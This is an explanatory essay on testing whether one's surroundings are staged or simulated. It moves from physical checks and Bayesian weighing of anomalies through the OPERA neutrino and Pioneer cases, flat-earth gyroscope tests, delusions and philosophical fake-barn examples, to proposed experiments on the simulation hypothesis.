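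The Station's doctor responds with a second lie. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Starflight, Simulation and Deception* (2014), he tells Abel that Abel had already more or less guessed the secret, and that the Station is a spaceship on its way to another planet. The lie is an effective defence because it rewards Abel for rejecting the first story and explains everything he has noticed so far. A subject who catches the designer in a lie should treat the confession as a new claim and test it against the remaining explanations.

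Abel's question was a good one because, if the doctor had answered that the spin provided the crew's weight, Abel could have checked the numbers. A wheel 150 feet across has to spin quickly, about six times a minute, to produce normal gravity at its rim. A reader of Centauri Dreams complains that the crews of fake starships in fiction never wonder why their gravity doesn't vary, or how the air supply can work perfectly for years.

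The end of Ballard's story reveals that Abel has found out the truth and kept quiet, and that he wasn't the first on board to do so, as the critic Bould explains in *Out of the Unknown*. The designers had taken the crew's silence as a sign that the deception was working. A real designer could make the same mistake, since a subject who has realized the set is fake may have good reasons not to mention it.

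### What makes a good check

The predicted difference should be much larger than the instrument's error. In the 100-metre wheel, a bottle on a kitchen scale reads 20 grams lighter on a shelf than on the floor, so a cheap scale is enough. Telling London from Paris with a pendulum takes a rigid rod and hours of timing, and a small mistake could produce a difference as large as the predicted one.

A check should also be quick to run, because the subject will want to run several that depend on different effects. Checks with a plumb line and a shadow take a few minutes each. A record of tidal changes in gravity is excellent evidence, but separating the tide from a daily temperature cycle takes about fifteen days.

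The best checks are ones the designer can pass only by rebuilding the set or making another reading wrong. The table compares four such checks for a crew who believe they are in orbit at 100 kilometres but are in a hangar at 52 degrees north.

| Check | In orbit | In the hangar | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let go of a pen | it floats | it falls | a diving aircraft, for about 25 seconds at a time |
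| Move the head 20 cm at the window | the view shifts 0.0001° | it shifts 2.9° if the screen is 4 m away | a large curved mirror, or head tracking that works for one viewer |
| Read a gyroscope | 4.2° a minute | 0.25° a minute | tipping the cabin upside down within 43 minutes |
| Read a compass every ten minutes | usually changes during each orbit | steady | coils and a program to vary the current |

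The compass is the weakest of the four checks because a designer can easily fake its readings without changing anything else. The pen is the strongest, provided that the subject hasn't accepted the designer's account of how the pen should behave.

The subject should use their own tools wherever possible. A designer can adjust a scale or a clock before handing it over, but has less control over a coin from the subject's pocket, a thread pulled from a sleeve or the subject's sense of balance. If only the designer's instruments are available, comparing readings from two places is safer than relying on one reading.

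Finally, the subject shouldn't announce the check, even to a friend. Many checks can pass for ordinary behaviour. Someone who leans from one side of a window to the other to check for parallax appears to be admiring the view, and a wet sock hung from a thread can serve as a plumb line while appearing to be drying.

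## Deciding what an odd reading means

Suppose the wet sock on its thread hangs at a slight angle to the door frame. The designer may have tilted the room, or a carpenter may have hung the door badly. How much the angle matters depends on how often genuine rooms have crooked doors and how plausible a fabrication was before the test.

### From one anomaly to a conclusion

The rule for combining the two is

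odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

where the ratio compares a fabricated environment with a genuine one. Take someone in an ordinary office who puts the odds of a fabrication at one to a million. If each anomaly is 50 times likelier in a fabricated environment, and the anomalies are independent, the odds grow like this:

| Independent anomalies | Odds of a fabrication | Probability |
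|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1 to 20,000 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1 to 400 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |

It takes four anomalies to make a fabrication more likely than not. Someone who wakes in a locked room after being abducted might reasonably start with the odds of a fabrication at one to a hundred, and would need only two anomalies.

Passed checks count as well. Suppose each check produces an anomaly in 50 percent of fabricated rooms and 1 percent of genuine ones, which gives the ratio of 50. The check then passes in 50 percent of fabricated rooms and 99 percent of genuine ones, so each pass roughly halves the odds of a fabrication. If the office worker runs 20 checks and gets four anomalies, someone who remembers only the anomalies will put the probability of a fabrication at 86 percent, but including the 16 passes lowers it to about 0.01 percent.

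### When several anomalies have one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the anomalies are independent. Four odd readings from the same kitchen scale may all come from one bent spring.

Suppose one scale in a hundred is faulty, and a faulty scale gives an anomaly every time. The probability of n anomalies in a row is then

genuine room: 0.99 × 0.01ⁿ + 0.01

fabricated room: 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.01

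| Anomalies in a row | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio from one scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 | 7.2 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |

After the second reading, each further anomaly from the same scale makes a fabrication less likely. A fabricated room produces an anomaly only half the time, so a broken scale explains an unbroken run better. Even if fabricated rooms produced one every time, the likelihood ratio from this scale could never exceed 100, because one genuine room in a hundred would show the same run. One anomaly from each of five separate instruments would be much stronger evidence, raising the office worker's probability of being in a fabricated room to 91 percent.

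*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that in an unbiased line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. In a biased line-up, 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95 percent. The paper also cites a rule in the Talmud that acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

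Separate instruments can also share a fault. Two scales are not independent if they sit on the same sagging shelf or if the environment's designer supplied both.

### False alarms

Even sound, independent instruments produce anomalies by chance. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a genuine room has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 checks. It has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one spurious anomaly and a 26 percent chance of producing two or more.

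Anyone judging another person's anomaly should ask how many checks that person ran, because one odd result in a single check means much more than one odd result in twenty checks.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If a subject treats a reading as odd when it misses the prediction by more than twice the instrument's typical random error, the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent. At three times that error, the rate falls to 0.27 percent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks falls to about 5 percent, but the subject will miss some small real effects. Keeping the twofold threshold and repeating every odd check once works about as well, because a random error that large has only a 5 percent chance of happening again.

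### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the same fault affects it every time. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock. Light would cover the 730 kilometres in 2.4 milliseconds, but the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, first issued on 23 September 2011, gave their speed as 20 parts per million above that of light. The team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos and believed its timing was accurate to within 10 nanoseconds, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

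Evidence from a supernova seen in 1987 suggested otherwise. Its neutrinos arrived within hours of its light. If they had been that much faster than light, they would have arrived more than three years before it. They had much less energy than CERN's neutrinos, though, so both results could in principle have been right.

The original pulses from CERN lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when within a pulse a given neutrino had left. In November the physicists repeated the measurement with pulses of three nanoseconds. About 20 neutrinos arrived, just as early as before. This ruled out a mistake about the departure times, but not an error in the clock at Gran Sasso, which both tests used.

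The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains how the clock caused the problem. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried a time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock. In December 2011 the team found that the signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007, and by February they had traced the delay to a badly connected cable. Less light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the clock run late, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 73 nanoseconds early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the error by making some arrivals look late.

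Particles from cosmic rays confirmed the explanation. Some of them crossed OPERA and then LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped around August 2008, stayed at the new value for three years and jumped back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. The jump was also 73 nanoseconds.

A third detector at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, had its own timing system. In March 2012 its team reported seven neutrinos, all travelling at the speed of light, within measurement error. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because they didn't depend on OPERA's clock. On 8 June, CERN reported that all four experiments at the site had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. OPERA's corrected figure was 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds.

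### Two spacecraft that slowed down too much

The Pioneer anomaly took much longer to explain. Pioneer 10 and 11, which NASA launched in 1972 and 1973, were slowing slightly more than gravity could account for as they left the solar system. The extra deceleration was 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², give or take 15 percent, or less than a ten-billionth of g. Over a year, it would leave a spacecraft about 430 kilometres short of its predicted position.

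Two spacecraft on different paths showed the same effect, and some physicists wondered whether the law of gravity was wrong. But the spacecraft had the same design, so a flaw in one was likely to be in the other.

One suspect was heat. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that gives off more heat in one direction gets a tiny push in the other:

acceleration = Q/(mc)

Here Q is the surplus power in that direction, m is the spacecraft's mass and c is the speed of light. For a spacecraft of about 250 kilograms, a surplus of 65 watts would be enough. The plutonium generators on each Pioneer gave off about 2,600 watts of heat at launch.

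The deceleration looked constant, but the data covered too short a period to rule out heat as the cause. Anderson, Lau and colleagues argued in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly* that the data did not support any proposed thermal model, because the heat should have fallen as the plutonium decayed. But plutonium-238 takes 88 years to lose half its power, so over the 11.5 years of data that researchers had analysed, the heat would have dropped by only about 9 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in the anomaly. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* recommended analysing the full 30 years of data, over which the heat would drop by 21 percent.

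Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, used recovered telemetry and 40-year-old blueprints to build a computer model of Pioneer 10 with about 3,300 surfaces. In the model, uneven heat produced about 80 percent of the deceleration. The remaining 20 percent was within the margin of error, which came mostly from not knowing how the paint on the generators had aged. The longer record also fitted a gradually weakening deceleration slightly better than a constant one. The paper appeared 14 years after the first published report of the anomaly.

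*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) disagrees. It averages two models to attribute only 12 percent of the anomaly to heat, and concludes that the anomaly is still a mystery. The 2012 result deserves more weight because its model is far more detailed and an independent fit to the tracking data gave a compatible answer. The condition of the old paint is too uncertain to tell whether the last 20 percent needs another explanation.

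### A gyroscope reading that nobody wanted

The OPERA physicists were right to doubt an anomalous result. The documentary *Behind the Curve* (2018) shows a group of flat-Earth believers who doubted an accurate reading.

The group bought a ring laser gyroscope for about $20,000, as the neurologist Steven Novella recounts in his review of the film (2019). They correctly predicted that it would drift by 15 degrees an hour if the Earth was turning, but they expected no drift. It drifted by 15 degrees an hour. Bob Knodel, a member of the group, says in the film that they were "not willing to accept that" and looked for ways to show that the gyroscope was detecting the motion of the sky instead, according to a transcript in Metabunk's *Debunked*. They enclosed it in metal to block "heavenly energies", but the drift didn't change, so they planned to try bismuth.

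Much of this was good practice. They made a prediction in advance, used a suitable instrument, and tested another explanation when they thought of one. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that it can be rational to protect a strong belief by blaming an extra assumption, such as the soundness of the instrument. But if the alternative explanation is unlikely, relying on it should still weaken the belief. Suppose someone is 10,000 to 1 sure that the Earth is still, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sky would turn gyroscopes at exactly 15 degrees an hour. The first reading cuts the odds to 100 to 1. If they also thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that such energies could get through the metal, the second reading cuts the odds to 10 to 1. A similar failure with bismuth would make them even.

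The believers did not lower their confidence after the odd reading. They also had no other evidence for their explanation, whereas the loose cable at Gran Sasso left a separate trace in the cosmic-ray timings. Their gyroscope drifted at the very rate the group had calculated for a turning Earth, although a fault could have produced any rate.

In December 2024 an American pastor took several flat-Earth believers to Antarctica to see the midnight sun, which most flat-Earth models can't explain. They agreed that it was real, but many believers who had stayed at home accused them of helping to fake the trip.

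A subject who is already convinced that the room is fake, or that it is real, can explain away any result that disagrees, for example by crediting a passed check to a clever designer or blaming an anomaly on the instrument's battery. It helps to write down beforehand which result would count against the favoured belief, and how to test any excuse for that result.

### When everyday life seems staged

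An illness can make people believe that their lives are a staged show. In *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), psychiatrist Joel Gold and philosopher Ian Gold describe five patients who believed that they were being filmed and broadcast as entertainment. The delusion is named after the 1998 film about a man whose home town is the set of a television show.

One of Joel Gold's patients travelled to New York to see whether the World Trade Center had really fallen, according to Hektoen International (2023). He suspected the news of the attacks was part of a show he believed he was in. The check made sense, because the towers would still have been standing if the news had been a hoax. But he couldn't learn from their absence whether anything else was staged.

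The trouble usually starts with something much smaller, such as a glance from a stranger or a phrase on the radio that seems to echo a private conversation. These things happen to everyone and are about as likely in an ordinary life as in a staged one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. To a person with this delusion, they can feel like overwhelming evidence. The Golds suggest that the mind has a system for detecting threats from other people, which stops working properly in psychosis. On that account, the person isn't being foolish, and a lesson in probability is unlikely to help.

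Delusions tend to draw on the technology of their time. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in 1810 who believed a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetised gases. In a recent American group of 201 patients with delusions, 104 had delusions about technology.

Physical tests can't help here. A pendulum swings at the same rate in a real street and on a film set, so it can't show whether the neighbours are actors. Constant checking may also do harm, since Bokhari and colleagues list anxiety and safety-seeking behaviour among the things that keep such beliefs going. Anyone who feels that ordinary events are secretly about them, especially if they are frightened or not sleeping, should talk to a doctor or someone they trust before running any more tests. Doctors have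 sometimes dismissed true reports as delusions, so an unlikely story deserves some checking before anyone calls it an illness.

### What a passed check proves

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. By this standard, passing a test that almost any fake would pass doesn't support the claim that an environment is real, however many times the subject repeats the test.

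A check that severely tests one rival explanation can be useless against another. Weighing the bottle on the shelf is a severe test for the 100-metre wheel, where the reading would drop by 20 grams. But if the scale shows only whole grams, the reading could stay the same in a wheel with a radius of more than two kilometres, or in a rocket of any size. A subject who gets the same reading on the shelf as on the floor should therefore rule out a small wheel, but not conclude that they are in London.

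Mayo treats severity as a property of the test, not as the probability that the claim is true. A subject who wants a probability can use the likelihood ratio. If genuine rooms pass a check 95 percent of the time and fakes pass 10 percent of the time, a pass favours a genuine room by 9.5 to 1. The pass rate for fakes is hard to estimate because it depends on what the designer has prepared for.

### Painted mules and fake barns

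No set of checks rules out every possible fake. Philosophers disagree about whether someone has to rule them all out to know where they are.

In "Epistemic Operators" (1970), Fred Dretske describes a father at the zoo who sees striped, horse-like animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son what they are. Dretske thinks the father knows that they are zebras. But the father hasn't checked that they aren't mules the zoo has cleverly painted, which would look the same to him. Dretske concludes that the father can know the animals are zebras without knowing that they aren't painted mules. On this view, a person who knows something has to have ruled out only the relevant alternatives, and painted mules aren't relevant unless there is some reason to suspect them.

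Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because an animal that is a zebra can't be a mule, and the father knows that. It sounds very odd to say, "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a painted mule." Some reply that he does know it isn't a mule, since zoos rarely have any reason to paint one. (In 2009 a zoo in Gaza did dye stripes on two donkeys, because real zebras were too expensive to bring in.)

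Alvin Goldman's "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge" (1976) describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside when he sees a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Henry is unaware that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road. Goldman concludes that Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. In surveys, many people without philosophical training say that he does know.

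The StB's false border posts come close to a real version of Goldman's example. A refugee who reached a genuine American post in 1948 would have correctly believed they were in Germany. But if a fake post would have been just as convincing, Goldman's reasoning implies that the refugee didn't know they were in Germany.

For Dretske, an office worker in London can know where she is without ruling out that she is in a rocket. A captive in a windowless room has a reason to suspect a fake, so the rocket may be a relevant alternative for the captive. In Goldman's example, fakes can matter even to someone who has no reason to suspect them, if enough of them are nearby. Neither philosopher gives an exact rule for when an alternative becomes relevant. Prior odds are a more practical guide for a subject choosing checks, because the subject can use them to decide how much to worry about a fake, rather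 than only whether to worry.

### What to do after an odd reading

Suppose the kitchen scale shows 1000 grams on the floor and 980 on the shelf, as it would in the 100-metre wheel.

1. **Recalibrate.** Set the scale to zero on the shelf and weigh the bottle there again. Then take it back to the floor. If it now reads 980 there too, the scale has drifted.
2. **Repeat.** Go up and down several times. A chance error will probably not come back, and steady drift will show up as a trend.
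3. **Change the instrument.** A phone's accelerometer should show the same drop of 2 percent. If only one scale ever shows it, suspect that scale.
4. **Change the principle.** In the wheel, a steel nut dropped from two metres should land 27 centimetres to one side, and a gyroscope should read 18 degrees a second. A weak battery in the scale can't affect either of them.
5. **Revise the belief.** Start from the prior odds, multiply by one likelihood ratio for each independent result, and include the checks that passed. If the oddity disappeared at an earlier step, leave the odds roughly where they were. If the scale, the phone, the nut and the gyroscope all give the values for a 100-metre wheel, even the office worker should believe it, because no ordinary fault would produce all four.

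## Testing whether the whole universe is simulated

A scale, a phone, a falling nut and a gyroscope can expose a spinning wheel because the subject knows from outside the wheel how each should behave in London. If the whole universe is a computer program, everyone who has measured gravity or the speed of light did so inside the program, so no value would look wrong.

People take this possibility seriously largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), he argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of those that could run such simulations do, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

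Olshin's goggle-wearer could ask people who saw the monitors directly, but nobody can make a similar check on the universe. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we have to estimate how probable a reading would be in a simulation, which depends on how the program works. Every proposed test therefore starts with a guess about the design, and a negative result is evidence only against that design. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, lists some traces that a program might leave, including the limits of a finite grid, rounding errors and shortcuts that save computation.

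### A universe on a grid

Physicists already simulate very small universes using lattice QCD, a method for calculating the strong nuclear force that replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. The simulated boxes are a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton), and the points are about a tenth of a femtometre apart. The computation required grows as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the box and b is the spacing between points, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as much computing.

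Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would notice if our universe were simulated on a grid. They assumed an early version of the method that takes little computation, with a cubic grid and none of the corrections that programmers now use to reduce grid errors.

All directions are equivalent in empty space, but not on a cubic grid, where the next point is a distance b away along an edge of the cube and 1.7 times as far along the diagonal through its middle. This difference hardly affects a wave that spans many points, but a wave only a few points long behaves differently in different directions. In quantum mechanics, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, so the most energetic particles are the best for detecting a grid.

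Particle physicists choose units in which the speed of light is 1 and a length can be written as one divided by an energy. In those units, the energy E of light in continuous space equals its momentum p. On the grid the rule becomes

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bp₁/2) + sin²(bp₂/2) + sin²(bp₃/2)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the parts of the momentum along the three edges. If bp is small, each sine is nearly equal to the quantity inside it, and the formula reduces to E = p in every direction. At higher momentum the directions separate:

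| Direction of travel | Number of such directions | Energy at a momentum of 1/b | Highest possible energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along an edge of the cube | 6 | 0.925/b | 1.76/b |
| Diagonally across a face | 12 | 0.944/b | 2.29/b |
| Toward a corner | 8 | 0.950/b | 2.63/b |

The grid therefore limits the energy of any particle, and the limit is about 50 percent higher toward the corners than along the edges.

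### How fine the grid would have to be

Three kinds of measurement limit the spacing. Physicists express the limits as 1/b, in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). One GeV is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass.

| Measurement | Lower limit on 1/b | Largest spacing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron | 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ m |
| Strength of electromagnetism, measured in two ways | 4 × 10⁸ GeV | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ m |
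| Highest-energy cosmic rays | 10¹¹ GeV | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ m |

An uncorrected grid would make the muon a slightly stronger magnet. In 2012 the muon's measured magnetic strength was above the theoretical value by 3.6 times the uncertainty. The first limit comes from attributing that whole gap to the grid. Physicists revised the theoretical value in 2025, partly using lattice QCD, and the gap largely disappeared. The first two limits are also easy to evade, because a better algorithm would remove the effects they depend on.

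Cosmic rays, which are mostly protons and other atomic nuclei from space, give the strongest limit. The most energetic one on record, from 1991, had about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts (eV) of energy, as much as a tennis ball served at 150 kilometres an hour. By the formula for light, a particle can have that much energy only if 1/b is at least 1.1 × 10²⁰ eV, or about 10¹¹ GeV, even if it is travelling toward a corner of the grid. The spacing can therefore be no more than about a trillionth of the width of a proton.

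Beane and colleagues reach the same figure from the drop in cosmic rays near this energy. A grid coarser than the limit would have cut off the cosmic rays at a lower energy than the one observed. The usual explanation for the cutoff is that very energetic protons lose energy by colliding with photons left over from the Big Bang. The paper puts the cutoff at 6 × 10²⁰ eV, whereas the usual figure is about 5 × 10¹⁹ eV, but the limit is only accurate to a factor of ten or so.

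If the grid causes the cutoff, the most energetic rays should form a cubic pattern on the sky. If the grid is somewhat finer, collisions with photons cause most of the cutoff, but a weaker pattern remains. Compared with continuous space, the directional part of the paper's formula raises the photon energy needed for a collision by a fraction b²p²/6 for protons moving along an edge of the grid and lowers it by b²p²/9 for protons moving toward a corner, where b is the grid spacing and p is the proton's momentum. At a momentum of 1/(2b), the energy needed is about 4 percent higher along an edge and 3 percent lower toward a corner. At a fixed momentum, halving the spacing makes these shifts four times smaller.

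### Looking for a cube in the sky

A cubic pattern would look the same after a quarter turn about any of three perpendicular axes. To search for patterns, astronomers split a map of the sky into components numbered by ℓ, with features about 180/ℓ degrees across. The ℓ = 1 component, or dipole, makes one side of the sky brighter than the other. A cubic pattern has no component at ℓ = 1, 2 or 3, so it should first appear at ℓ = 4, with features about 45 degrees across.

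The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has the largest collection of such rays. *Large-scale anisotropies of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays measured at the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) reports 19 years of data. Above 8 × 10¹⁸ eV, the data show a dipole 6.8 times larger than its uncertainty. It points about 115 degrees from the centre of our galaxy, which suggests the rays come from other galaxies, according to *Large-scale cosmic ray anisotropies with 19 years of data* (2024).

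Apart from the dipole, only ℓ = 17 at 4 to 8 × 10¹⁸ eV and ℓ = 8 at 16 to 32 × 10¹⁸ eV were stronger than in 99 percent of random skies. With at least 17 components in each of four energy ranges, chance alone should produce about 0.7 such excesses on average, and two or more about one time in seven. A cubic pattern can have an ℓ = 8 component, but ℓ = 4 should appear with it, and both should grow with energy. In the highest energy range, ℓ = 8 did not exceed the 99 percent level.

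A newer analysis of Auger data, *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions* (2026), again finds the dipole, along with signs of an extra patch of rays around the constellation Centaurus above 32 × 10¹⁸ eV. A nearby source or group of sources would produce a single patch like this, whereas a cubic grid would also produce matching patches on the opposite side of the sky and at right angles.

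None of these studies was designed to find a grid, and they could easily have missed one. If 1/b is at the limit, the photon energy needed for a collision differs between edges and corners by about 3 percent at 32 × 10¹⁸ eV and by only 0.2 percent at 8 × 10¹⁸ eV. Rays energetic enough to show a strong pattern are very rare, and magnetic fields bend their paths. Many of them are probably nuclei heavier than a proton, whose energy is divided among dozens of particles, so the true limit on the spacing may be looser. Auger also doesn't cover the northernmost part of the sky. *New full-sky studies* (2025) fills that gap with data from the Telescope Array in Utah and measures every component up to ℓ = 20.

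The data are therefore consistent with any grid spacing smaller than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. Many physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the spacing could be roughly 100 million times smaller than the limit before it reached that scale. The search for the pattern is a severe test of little besides a coarse cubic grid. A simulation that used a different kind of grid would leave a different pattern, and one without a grid might leave no pattern at all.

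Finding a cubic pattern would not prove that the universe is simulated either. Space might be grainy without anyone having programmed it, and Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction could also make physics differ by direction. A cubic pattern would favour a simulation to the extent that cubic grids are more common in programs than in unprogrammed universes, and nobody knows how common they are in either.

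### Computing only what someone sees

Some video games have no fixed grid for the whole world. *No Man's Sky* has more than 18 quintillion planets and generates each one only when a player gets there. In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) assume that a simulated universe with limited computing power would likewise work out the result of an experiment only when the information became available to an observer.

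Their tests use the double-slit experiment, in which particles form stripes on a screen unless detectors record which slit each particle goes through. In the simplest test, the experimenter leaves the detectors on but unplugs the cables to the recording device. If the stripes return, they would take it as support for their theory. In another test, the experimenter saves the screen pattern on one USB drive and the slit data on a second, repeats this many times, and destroys half of the slit drives at random before looking at any patterns. The theory predicts stripes only on the screen drives whose matching slit drives were destroyed.

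Standard quantum mechanics already predicts what will happen, without any reference to observers. A particle that passes through slit 1 leaves the detector in one state, and a particle that passes through slit 2 leaves it in another. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the waves from the two slits, the brightness at a point on the screen is

½|ψ₁|² + ½|ψ₂|² + Re(ψ₁\*ψ₂ × overlap)

The last term produces the stripes. The overlap is 1 if the two detector states are identical and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. A working detector makes the overlap nearly 0, so there should be no stripes, and unplugging a cable afterwards or smashing a USB drive a week later doesn't change that.

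Experiments already support the idea that interference can fade without anyone observing the particles. In 2004 physicists in Vienna heated large carbon molecules with a laser and then sent them through a set of gratings. The hotter molecules gave off light that carried away information about their positions, and the interference pattern faded even though nobody collected the light.

Another proposed test uses the quantum eraser, an experiment with pairs of linked photons. One photon of each pair hits a screen. The other goes to one of four detectors, two of which reveal which slit the pair came from and two of which erase that information. Campbell and colleagues correctly say that, for each erasing detector, the hits whose partners reached it form stripes. But the two sets of stripes are offset, so the bright stripes of one fall on the dark stripes of the other. Together they add up to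 a pattern with no stripes, because cos² + sin² = 1. The full set of hits therefore looks the same whether or not the slit information is erased.

The paper uses only the cos² stripes for all the erased photons. It concludes that someone could look at where the first photon landed and predict whether the slit information about its partner would survive:

probability that it survives = 1 ÷ (1 + 2cos²(πx/a))

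where x is the position on the screen and a is the distance between stripes. This gives one-third at a bright stripe and certainty at a dark one. With both sets of stripes included, the probability is one-half everywhere.

The most elaborate test has the same problem. An experimenter looks at the screen first and decides up to half a minute later whether to keep the slit information. The paper argues that any result would be a glitch in reality, evidence for a simulation or a paradox. The argument fails because it assumes that the unsorted hits form stripes whenever the information is erased, while standard theory predicts no stripes at any stage.

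The test with the unplugged cables is still fair, because quantum mechanics would be wrong if the stripes returned. But their return would also fit the older idea that human consciousness, rather than a computer, determines when a quantum result becomes definite.

### What a simulation would cost

Another approach is to look for limits on what a simulator could compute. The science fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed in 2001 that we see no aliens because we live in a kind of planetarium that makes the universe look empty. He estimated that a civilisation with the power output of a whole galaxy could run a perfect simulation of our present civilisation, but that no conceivable machine could contain a human culture spread across about 100 light years. If he is right, people could test the idea by settling other star systems, although this would take centuries.

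Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, made a more detailed estimate. The most information that a region of radius R and total energy E can contain is

bits = 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, this is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Multiplying the two gives the least energy needed to write down the starting state:

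| Simulation | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in it |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² J | the mass of 140,000 Suns |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J | two minutes of sunlight |

The low-resolution figure depends on the neutrinos that cross the Earth. The most energetic one detected had about 10¹⁷ eV, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, and Vazza assumes that the program must resolve details of that size throughout the planet. His method requires fewer bits than an ordinary three-dimensional grid, which would need about 6 × 10⁸⁹ cells of that size.

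An advanced civilisation might be able to supply as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, but running the program is much harder. Light crosses one of the smallest simulated details in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza calculates that a black hole, the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, would need 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds to simulate one second on Earth. That is about 1.3 million years, though the preprint gives 14 million. If such a computer ran for the present age of the universe, it would simulate less than three hours on Earth.

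The people inside wouldn't notice the delay, because a simulated clock and a simulated brain slow down together. A second would feel like a second however long it took to compute. The calculation shows that the simulators would have to wait an extraordinarily long time, but it doesn't give the inhabitants anything to measure.

### Cheaper simulations and stranger universes

A simulator could also leave out most of the detail. A neutrino that crosses the Earth matters to people only if a detector registers it, so the program could generate a plausible reading without computing the particle's path through 12,000 kilometres of rock. Vazza himself allows the simulator to invent data for astronomers, and it's not obvious why it couldn't do the same for neutrino physicists.

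Bostrom's and Vazza's estimates differ almost entirely because they assume the program has to compute different amounts of the world. Bostrom counted only the work of simulating human brains and put the total for everyone who has ever lived at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He thought a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of human history in less than a millionth of a second. Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations for every simulated second.

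A simulation that leaves things out must still keep what different people observe consistent. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, a reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how any code could give consistent answers to every question without simulating the whole universe, and suggests that climate scientists could use such a method. Vazza likewise argues that once several people share a world and do experiments in it, the program soon has to simulate the Earth in great detail. He accepts that his limits don't apply to a program that simulates only one person's brain and feeds it a hallucination.

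His limits also assume that the simulators live under physical laws like ours. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he sampled a million imaginary universes with different values for the constants of nature, and in some of them the low-resolution Earth would run in real time on the power of one nuclear reactor. He thinks the question can't be tested if the laws themselves are different. For example, conscious creatures in the game *Pac-Man* would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and couldn't discover gravity or a third dimension.

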